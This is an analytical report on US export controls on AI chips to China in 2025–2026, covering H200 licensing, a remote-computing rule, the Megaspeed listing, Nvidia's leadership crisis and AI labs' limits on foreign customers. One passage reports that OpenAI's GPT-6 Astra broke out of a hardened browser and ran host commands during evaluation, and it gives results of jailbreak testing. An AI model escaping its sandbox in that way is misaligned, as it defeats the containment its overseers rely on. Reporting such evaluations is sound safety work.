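BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for a chip as powerful as the H200. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it considers each application separately if the exporter can show three things:

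- The sale will not reduce the worldwide production capacity available to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer has procedures for complying with export rules, including checks on its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance and security.

The first condition has the same aim as the GAIN AI Act, but BIS decides whether an exporter has met it. The rule applies only to chips below set limits on processing and memory speed, and Blackwell chips exceed those limits. It also caps China's purchases at half of American sales of the same product, according to Forkast, a trade publication.

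Nvidia then bargained over the terms of the licences. Officials wanted sellers to identify a Chinese cloud company's customers before shipping, and to vet any customer buying more than a few thousand chips. On a call in January with more than a dozen officials, Teter said he had met with Trump and Huang about the exports and that Trump "wants this to go fast". He called the requirement on cloud customers a deal-killer, and Nvidia asked to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which republishes a report by the news site Semafor.

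Chinese buyers also suggested changes to the licence conditions. Commerce showed Nvidia the proposed conditions, Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, relayed the two companies' edits to the government, according to a congressional summary of his testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had asked Teter to join the call. It is unclear whether officials accepted any of the changes. Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed licence conditions with applicants, and that the final conditions were robust and protected national security.

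Commerce has a point, since a condition that no buyer can meet is effectively a ban. But Teter's remark shows how a president's personal interest can affect a process he does not attend. An official who objected to a loose condition would have had to wonder whether he was opposing Nvidia or Trump.

Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of this cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Those agencies could formally have appealed as far as the President, but there was little point because Trump had announced the policy himself. Meanwhile, BIS was keeping exporters to friendly countries waiting for months. Staff shortages alone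 cannot explain the difference, since the same short-staffed bureau handled both sets of applications.

### Nearly 900,000 approvals and very few shipments

For months only the government and the companies knew how many chips BIS had approved, until Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records under the Export Control Reform Act. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, and most of the rest were AMD's MI325X.

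An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100. In about five months, BIS therefore approved more than eleven times as much Nvidia computing power for China as India or the UAE could have bought in three years under the basic quota in Biden's Diffusion Rule.

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and they account for 31 percent of all the chips approved. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks.

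The criticism is fairer for Tencent than for the others. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out that the Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025 but did not add Alibaba, Baidu and BYD until June 2026, after the period the records cover. Only 17 percent of the approved chips were for a company already on the list when BIS approved the sale.

By mid-July 2026 hardly any of these chips had reached China. In late February an official in charge of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). About ten Chinese firms had permission to buy by May, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. On 14 July Kessler confirmed the first deliveries and called them "very few", according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese companies wanted the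 chips, and Forkast cites reports that they had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each. Lutnick blamed Beijing, which was reluctant to let them import the chips.

The effect on the American lead in computing power depends heavily on whether one counts the chips permitted or the chips delivered. The United States had nearly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing resources in 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *The H200 Paradox*, a blog post by Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, cites think tanks that expected sales up to the cap to increase China's AI computing power by 250 percent, to 3.5 times its previous level. An American lead of ten to one would then fall to just under three to one if American capacity stayed the same, though American capacity was growing fast. The lead would shrink further if factories were fully booked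 and each chip for China meant one fewer for an American buyer. BIS's first condition is meant to prevent that loss to American buyers.

The ratio barely changed at the level of deliveries Kessler described. The 250 percent estimate measures what Washington was prepared to allow. It is more useful for judging the government's motives, because officials could not have been sure in January that Beijing would spare them the consequences.

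### The case for selling and the case against

Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. He also told Congress that even Blackwell sales to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang has a financial interest in that conclusion, but people with no stake in Nvidia have reached a similar one. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that critics of looser export controls assume a decisive breakthrough is near. If it isn't, the controls may fail to hold China back while cutting American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market.

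That argument depends on the Brookings article's claim that AI progress had reached a plateau. The claim looks weaker than it did when the article was published, because by June 2026 the Commerce Department was worried enough about Anthropic's newest models to bar all foreigners from using them.

The H200 decision drew objections from both parties. Sullivan told the *New York Times* that it was "nuts". He believes the most advanced AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never give up to a competitor. Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned Congress in January 2026 that the chips would speed up China's military modernisation. A group of Democratic senators pointed out that DeepSeek had named its lack of advanced American chips as its biggest impediment.

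Critics also disagree with Kessler about whether a small number of H200s matters. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026) contends that even limited sales help China's AI companies and military by closing a quality gap that domestic chips cannot. Moolenaar's letter argues instead that progress depends on total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip. On his view, a few thousand H200s would change little. FDD's concern is more plausible for a particular military system, which might need only a modest number of good chips, than for the race to train the best model. Huang answers that the Chinese military would avoid American chips for security reasons. However, it could still buy services from a Chinese company that uses them.

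China's response to the H200 is evidence against the argument that selling it American chips will make it dependent on them. A few days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks said that China was rejecting it because it wanted semiconductor independence, according to Particle News' *Congress demands H200 export rationale*. Beijing was also reported to be considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its own chip industry. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) had predicted that the approach would fail on other grounds, arguing that the White House had copied its strategy from the contest over 5G phone networks and misunderstood how AI differs.

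Sacks's supporters could answer that Beijing's resistance proves him right that Nvidia's chips threaten Huawei's growth, since Chinese officials would otherwise have no reason to keep them out. This is a reasonable inference about what Beijing feared, but selling chips to China cannot slow its chip industry if its government refuses to let them in.

### Whim or bargain

Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Gordon in August 2025 that she blamed Trump's chip decisions on "political whim and personalist politics" rather than careful calculation about Chinese military power. In personalist politics, decisions depend on a leader and his personal ties instead of on institutions. The alternative explanation is that Trump struck a rational bargain, giving up something of moderate value for something worth more.

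Lind was talking about the H20, the chip whose sale is easiest to see as part of a bargain with China. China had cut off materials that American carmakers and arms manufacturers could not quickly replace, the United States relaxed several controls at once, and the H20 was the weakest chip in the dispute. A president with no ties to Huang might have made the same trade. Lind's criticism of the revenue share is more persuasive. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and if the chip was safe enough to sell, national security didn't justify holding up the licence until Nvidia agreed to pay.

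It is harder to identify what the United States received for approving sales of the H200. The truce was already in place, and Meeks called the approval a unilateral concession. He and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Commerce for the text of any agreement with Beijing and an assessment of the chip's military potential, but the administration published neither. Perhaps Trump wanted to preserve the truce. Shepardson and Freifeld report, citing Meeks's criticism of Commerce, that by July 2026 the department had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade. That suggests a general policy of not provoking Beijing. But Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying the H200, so the approval cannot create much goodwill.

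The money was also too small to explain the decision. At $27,000 a chip, the government's 25% share of the revenue from 580,000 H200s would be about $3.9 billion, less than a thousandth of a year's federal revenue. The government could collect only on chips that Nvidia shipped. Trump may still have cared about the money. He defended the sales by saying "we're going to be making 25%", and he had haggled over the percentage in person.

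Huang is an imperfect witness to that negotiation, since he answered that he did not know or could not recall 260 times in the same interview, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). But he remembered the price precisely, and Teter also told Congress that Trump had negotiated with Huang personally. Huang also testified that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom before the approval. In a market worth $100 billion a year, even a small effect on the decision would have justified the gift, but no one has produced evidence that it had any.

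Congress could object to the sales but not prevent them. Mast's AI Overwatch Act, introduced in December 2025, would treat chip sales to adversaries like arms sales and require the government to notify Congress first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Introl reports that his committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. A bill needs the approval of both chambers and the President's signature, whereas BIS needed only to publish a notice in the Federal Register to loosen the rule.

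The H20 arguably met the strategic account's test of adding little to what China could already get, and the H200 did not. Trump's claim that sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers is at least a strategic reason, but it applies equally to Blackwell, which he withheld. The commercial account can explain the H200 sales but not the decision to withhold Blackwell, the chip Nvidia most wanted to sell. The recorded difference between the two chips is that Trump met near-unanimous opposition to selling Blackwell in October. Evidence of whether he met the same opposition to selling the H200 in December would help most in settling how far Lind's charge holds.

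## The November 2026 rule on remote computing and the crisis at Nvidia

While US officials argued over which chips Nvidia could sell to China, Chinese companies could rent better ones in Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule restricting those rentals. Jensen Huang, who had argued harder than any other executive for access to China, had resigned from Nvidia days earlier, and the company reinstated him a week after the rule came out. He was not there to call the President on Nvidia's behalf for eleven days, so the episode offers a rough test of his influence.

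| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November | Trump reportedly authorises a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips |
| 11 November | News reports describe a draft rule and a dispute between cabinet members |
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 15–16 November | BIS releases the rule |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect |
| 20 November | Trump argues for Huang's return at a press conference |
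| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang, and BIS puts his former customer Megaspeed on the Entity List |

### What the rule requires

BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of this performance to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An H100 or H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Fewer than half as many of Nvidia's newer GB300s would reach the threshold.

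WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low and points out that Biden's Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But that rule's allowance counted every chip in an order, while the new threshold counts only the computing power that restricted customers receive, so a huge data centre can stay below it by serving few Chinese companies. The threshold is still strict compared with the chip sales the administration has approved. By May 2026, BIS had allowed Tencent alone to buy 150,000 chips, two hundred times as many as the threshold permits.

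BIS also tried to block the obvious ways around the threshold. It counts data centres that share work as one, and it includes access that a Chinese company obtains through an intermediary. Exporters, including Nvidia and the companies that build servers, have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, even though they never deal with those customers themselves. If the operator cannot or will not say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew a licence was necessary.

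Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale had until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS did not explain what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no licence by the deadline. That could easily happen, given the backlog at BIS. The threat of restrictions also means little to an operator that does not plan to buy more American chips.

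Under the rule, BIS decides each rental application separately instead of banning rentals, and it exempts computing power that only runs a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks products or videos. Legal 500 expects the exemption to help some social media and online shopping companies.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. A draft reported on 11 November covered seven countries. Companies based in the United States can still send chips to their own operations in the five countries if the supplier reports to BIS every month. They are not exempt from the limit on rentals, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still has to count its Chinese customers. The limit also applies in the United Arab Emirates, which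 otherwise kept the favourable terms it won in July.

The new rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the parts that BIS removed. But with it the Trump administration also returned to a general rule, after relying mainly on deals with individual governments. Biden's officials had limited how much computing power a country could buy, while Trump's limited how much Chinese companies could use.

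BIS says its 2023 rule already covered rentals, for example in data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it urges anyone who broke that rule to report the violation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable". If a court accepted them, some operators could be liable for contracts they had reasonably thought were legal.

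### Megaspeed and the department with the pen

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, ran data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect it helped Chinese companies obtain chips they were not allowed to buy. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the government opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation.

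Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, though the US and Malaysian governments have not publicly confirmed this. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that he had no evidence against Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Singapore's police were still investigating.

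The Entity List was the obvious tool against a company under this sort of suspicion, but BIS had added nobody to it since October 2025. On 11 November, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting six days earlier. Lutnick reportedly said he did not know why the company was not listed and would look into it. Commerce denied the conversation took place, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*.

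Two days later Bessent said publicly that Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (posted by Rupar, 2026). By then he had an interest in blaming someone else, but he described the disagreement on the record, so it is much better established than the exchange in the Situation Room.

Under the committee's voting rules, Commerce should probably have lost, because a majority can add a company and State, Defense and Treasury would have three of the five votes. The Trade Representative has no vote. If Treasury, which does not always take part, had stayed out, State and Defense would have needed the support of Energy, whose position is unknown. But Bessent complained about who controlled the drafting, not about losing a vote. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it could delay a listing even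 without the votes to defeat it, much as BIS could delay a licence.

IBTimes UK reports that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick since autumn 2025 to list Megaspeed, and that he resisted because doing so could worsen trade tensions with China. When officials raised the company with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, he told them it was "a decision for the secretary". In May 2026, before Trump travelled to China, Lutnick personally received a memo from Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, about the security risks.

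Nvidia's influence is another possible explanation. In late summer 2025, Singapore detained Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive unrelated to Jensen Huang. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler to ask whether BIS was involved, and it was not. In the following weeks, BIS staff were ordered to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid spy scandal*.

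The truce with China is the better explanation for the missing listings. The administration had also held back from listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than a hundred other companies, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. Nvidia had no obvious reason to protect most of them, and it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. But Nvidia did have a reason to want a narrow investigation, so the call to Kessler may help explain how BIS treated its investigators.

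The organisational-role account correctly places Commerce against the listing and Defense for it, but it explains their reasons less well. It implies that the Trade Representative's office, which negotiates with Beijing, should have worried most about the truce, yet the office favoured listing Megaspeed. Lutnick had also opposed offering China Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year earlier, so he did not always side with the exporters.

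Trump's role is less clear. The Business Times, citing Axios, reports that on 5 November he authorised a crackdown on suspected diverters for the third time that year, after consulting Elon Musk. Lutnick appeared to agree when Bessent confronted him but said he needed to check with the President. If the report is right, a cabinet member delayed something that Trump had already approved twice, which counts against Krasner's view that presidents control the questions they care about. But Trump also wanted good relations with Xi, and Lutnick may have concluded that Trump did not intend the earlier orders to be carried out. The wording of those orders would help to settle this.

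The officials who favoured tighter controls eventually got a much broader measure than one listing. BIS (2026) credited the remote computing rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which Rubio runs. Commerce, which usually drafts such rules, did not draft this one.

### What Huang's absence could have changed

Huang's resignation cannot explain why the government wrote the rule. News outlets were already reporting on the draft while he still ran Nvidia, and 132 pages of regulation take more than a few days to write. His absence could at most explain why nobody stopped or weakened the rule at the end.

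There are reasons to think it did. He had dealt with Trump in person before the decisions on the H20 and the H200. His interim replacement, the finance chief Colette Kress, had no comparable relationship with the President and had to present Nvidia's quarterly results on 17 November. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, expected Nvidia to lose influence in Washington. Investors apparently agreed. The day after he resigned, shares in the Chinese model developers Z.AI and MiniMax fell by 12 percent and 8.4 percent respectively.

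The list shrank from seven countries to five, which suggests that Huang was not the main obstacle to a stricter rule. If he had been, the list should have stayed the same or grown once he left. This evidence is weak, because the draft could have been weeks old when reporters saw it, and foreign governments or other companies may have got the two countries removed.

The effects of Huang's absence are also hard to separate from those of the scandal that caused it. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American officials knew of his connection to Alice Huang and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies this. The Justice Department said in November that it had reached no conclusion, and Jensen Huang later testified that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had given her confidential information. But the report made any leniency towards Nvidia politically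 risky. By the time he resigned two weeks after it appeared, Republicans had also just lost control of Congress in the midterm elections.

The scandal damaged Lutnick too. HeadTopics cites two people who said senior White House officials were discussing whether to force him out. If he was the one holding back a crackdown, his loss of authority may have mattered more than Huang's absence.

Unlike the deaths that Jones and Olken studied, Huang's departure was connected to the policy in dispute. Hindustan Times, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Rubio sent Trump a memo about Huang's relationship that stated the findings of a CIA report more strongly than the report did. The information later reached the press. Officials who wanted tighter controls therefore helped to set off the events that removed Huang, and the council that Rubio runs helped to write the rule. The immediate cause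 of the resignation was a report of another relationship, with an employee who reported to him, so its exact date was partly an accident, but there was already pressure for a new rule.

### Huang's return and the listing of Megaspeed

Nvidia's board first said it did not intend to take Huang back. Trump then sent Vice President JD Vance and other officials to change its mind, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). Huang testified that Vance offered to have administration officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Huang denies that Trump pressured the board, but Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do" and that the government had found no security problem. Newt Gingrich, normally an ally of Trump, called the reinstatement "profoundly wrong".

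Trump said the fall in share prices had "probably" influenced his thinking. According to The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board*, Nvidia's shares opened 33 percent higher on the day Huang returned, which added roughly a trillion dollars to the company's value. Part of that rise may reflect relief that the White House stood behind Nvidia. The rise is also weak evidence of Huang's value as a lobbyist on China, because Chinese customers accounted for only about 8 percent of revenue in the quarter to July, according to Observer.

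Trump had gone to unusual lengths to restore Huang, but he left the rule in place after Huang's return, even though Huang had every reason to oppose it. This is the clearest evidence from the eleven days that policy did not depend only on Huang's access to the President. However, the test was short. Companies could send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, and officials could still soften the rule by approving most applications, which would attract much less attention than withdrawing it.

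BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on the day Huang came back. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" that they would divert chips but does not state that any of them had. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

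Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, said the listing would have "zero" effect because BIS had not applied a provision that extends American controls to goods made abroad, and most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. But HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) adds that foreign-made chips are still covered if they fall under American rules for some other reason. Many advanced chips do, because the November rule kept an existing control on foreign-made AI chips, so McGuire probably overstated his case.

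Even so, the listing did little harm to Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months earlier. It also did little harm to Trump's relations with Beijing, because none of the seven entries is for a company in China, and DeepSeek and CXMT remained off the list. The administration answered its critics on Megaspeed while mostly keeping to the policy that Lutnick had reportedly defended.

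### The December hearings

Huang spent nearly twelve hours answering questions from leaders of two House committees on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. But he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In November 2025 he had said Nvidia had found "no diversion". Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to investors, and that he said the earlier statement was truthful given what Nvidia's investigations had found.

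John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, said Huang had also stopped calling chip smuggling "fake news" and had begun to soften his opposition to bills against it, according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*. Political pressure probably explains the change. But Huang still argued that restricting American suppliers could help Huawei, Ozimek (2026) reports in *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony*.

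Nvidia also created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* describes a new system, Fleet Intelligence, meant to help detect diverted chips. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had concluded from Teter's testimony that Nvidia's controls were more suited to a maker of video game chips.

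Huang testified that he had regularly deleted his messages, including those with Trump, though he promised to keep them in future. Investigators may therefore never recover some of the best evidence about his influence, and historians will have trouble establishing what he and Trump said to each other before the decisions on the H20 and H200. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) also reports that the White House sent Huang guidance before he testified, and that he said the White House had asked Nvidia for the $25 million donation to Trump's ballroom. He denies any link between the donation and chip policy.

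Congress also wanted to question Commerce. The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refused to appear, and the White House then agreed to an interview on 17 December. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January, planned to call Lutnick and Rubio as witnesses, according to WSVN's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. Questioning them together, or at least comparing their answers, could clarify why Rubio's memo had so little effect for six months.

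Members of both parties promoted four bills. Two of them, the AI Overwatch Act and the Remote Access Security Act, had been before Congress for most of the year. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where advanced chips are, to make smuggling harder. The Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China.

The Remote Access Security Act overlaps most with the November rule and would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority to issue it. But the act would not require BIS to use that authority strictly, so a later administration could still approve most rentals. The AI Overwatch Act would constrain officials more by bringing Congress into decisions that BIS now makes alone.

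Supporters hoped to attach some of these measures to the annual defence bill. An attempt to pass the GAIN AI Act that way had failed a year earlier, but this time the Republican leaders of both chambers had publicly endorsed tighter controls. In early December the two House committees published the 253-page record of Huang's interview and urged Congress to pass an export control law by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). The bills were still pending, and Trump could veto any that passed.

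## Laboratories' own limits on foreign customers

Nvidia spent much of 2025 and 2026 asking the US government for permission to sell more abroad, but the American companies that develop the leading models sometimes turned away foreign customers when no legal order required them to. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, and Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, both did this, although the two men have argued for quite different export policies.

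| Date | Company | Limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Blocks developers in China and other unsupported places | Enforcement of its existing list of countries |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Bars companies under control from unsupported countries | Military and intelligence use, distillation |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Gives Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Risk of cyberattacks |
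| September 2026 | OpenAI | Sells GPT-6 Astra widely but limits its advanced cyber functions | Risk of cyberattacks |

### Users in China and companies with Chinese owners

In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China to warn that from 9 July it would block their access to its application programming interface (API), which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. BNN Bloomberg (2024) describes the block as enforcing an existing policy. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news service, OpenAI at the time supported 188 countries and regions, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. Lu notes in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that Russia, Iran and North Korea were also missing from the list of supported countries.

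GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that OpenAI gave no specific reason for the block. A Chinese newspaper guessed that the company was concerned about legal compliance and data security. OpenAI had little consumer business in China to lose because the government had already blocked ChatGPT, but it did lose developers. Alibaba and Zhipu, a Chinese model company, immediately invited them to switch, as supporters of chip exports would have predicted.

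Anthropic already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies were still getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from unsupported countries, including any more than half owned by companies based there. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That overlooks OpenAI's earlier block, although Anthropic's ban was new in covering Chinese-owned companies outside China.

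Anthropic gave two main reasons. Authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services, so a subsidiary might use Anthropic's models to build products for the Chinese military. Chinese developers could also copy the models' abilities through distillation and compete with American companies around the world.

Concern about distillation explains only part of the ban. A foreign subsidiary is a convenient place to collect a model's answers for training a rival, but the ban also covers Chinese-owned carmakers and shops that have no plans to train one. A laboratory worried only about copying could have excluded AI developers and looked for accounts that sent a suspicious number of questions. The ban's breadth fits the military concern better, though it may also reflect the difficulty of telling what customers do with the answers.

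An executive told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic's leadership wanted to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of its technology, and that the ban would affect revenue. How much revenue Anthropic lost depended on enforcement, which was weak at first. Osawa writes in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic "quietly flourished in China" because businesses got round its restrictions. The company later began to require some customers to provide government identification and a photograph of themselves. A founder in Beijing lost access the same week, though he did not know whether the new policy was the cause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had a rule against Chinese customers well before they enforced it strictly, and for a while they could take a public position on China while losing less revenue than the rule implied.

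### Mythos for fifty organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from almost everyone, including most Americans. It is a general-purpose model, but it was so good at programming that it had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, which attackers could exploit before anyone repaired them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave defenders early access to the model. They included eleven outside launch partners, all American organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

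Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The list price was $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a user sent and $125 per million that the model produced. Anthropic has not published an estimate of what it would have earned from a general release.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and for most of them, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the *Financial Times*, lists fourteen of the countries. The fourteen, all friendly to the United States, include Australia, France,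 Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic's announcements do not name the person or team that chose the partners.

Anthropic said it could not release Mythos generally because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to prevent misuse. About a week later it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos blocked from doing cybersecurity work. The two decisions are consistent because refusing all such work is much easier than helping defenders while refusing attackers.

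### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI was less restrictive at first. It introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in mid-April 2026 and GPT-5.5-Cyber at the end of the month through Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved security workers. Dataconomy (2026) reports that OpenAI spoke of "democratizing" cyber defence and offered vetted organisations $10 million in grants. In August, OpenAI added two levels of access for approved defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

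GPT-6 Astra made OpenAI more cautious. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target after a person has given it only a general goal.

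OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during one evaluation. In another, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI also tested whether users could trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters behind the model for requests it doesn't refuse.

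OpenAI announced on 1 September that a small group of "alpha testers" would get GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions first, followed by approved defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Other customers could soon buy the rest of the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a release to selected organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. OpenAI attributes the limits to its framework but does not say who applied it.

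### Foreign governments and banks at the door

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among the first foreign institutions to try Mythos. The institute found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks, according to Raconteur.

Large American banks got early access to Mythos, while European banks had to wait. On 21 April, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) cited three people who expected European banks to get access soon. The same day, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports. Three weeks later, European banks still could not test their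 defences against Mythos, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026).

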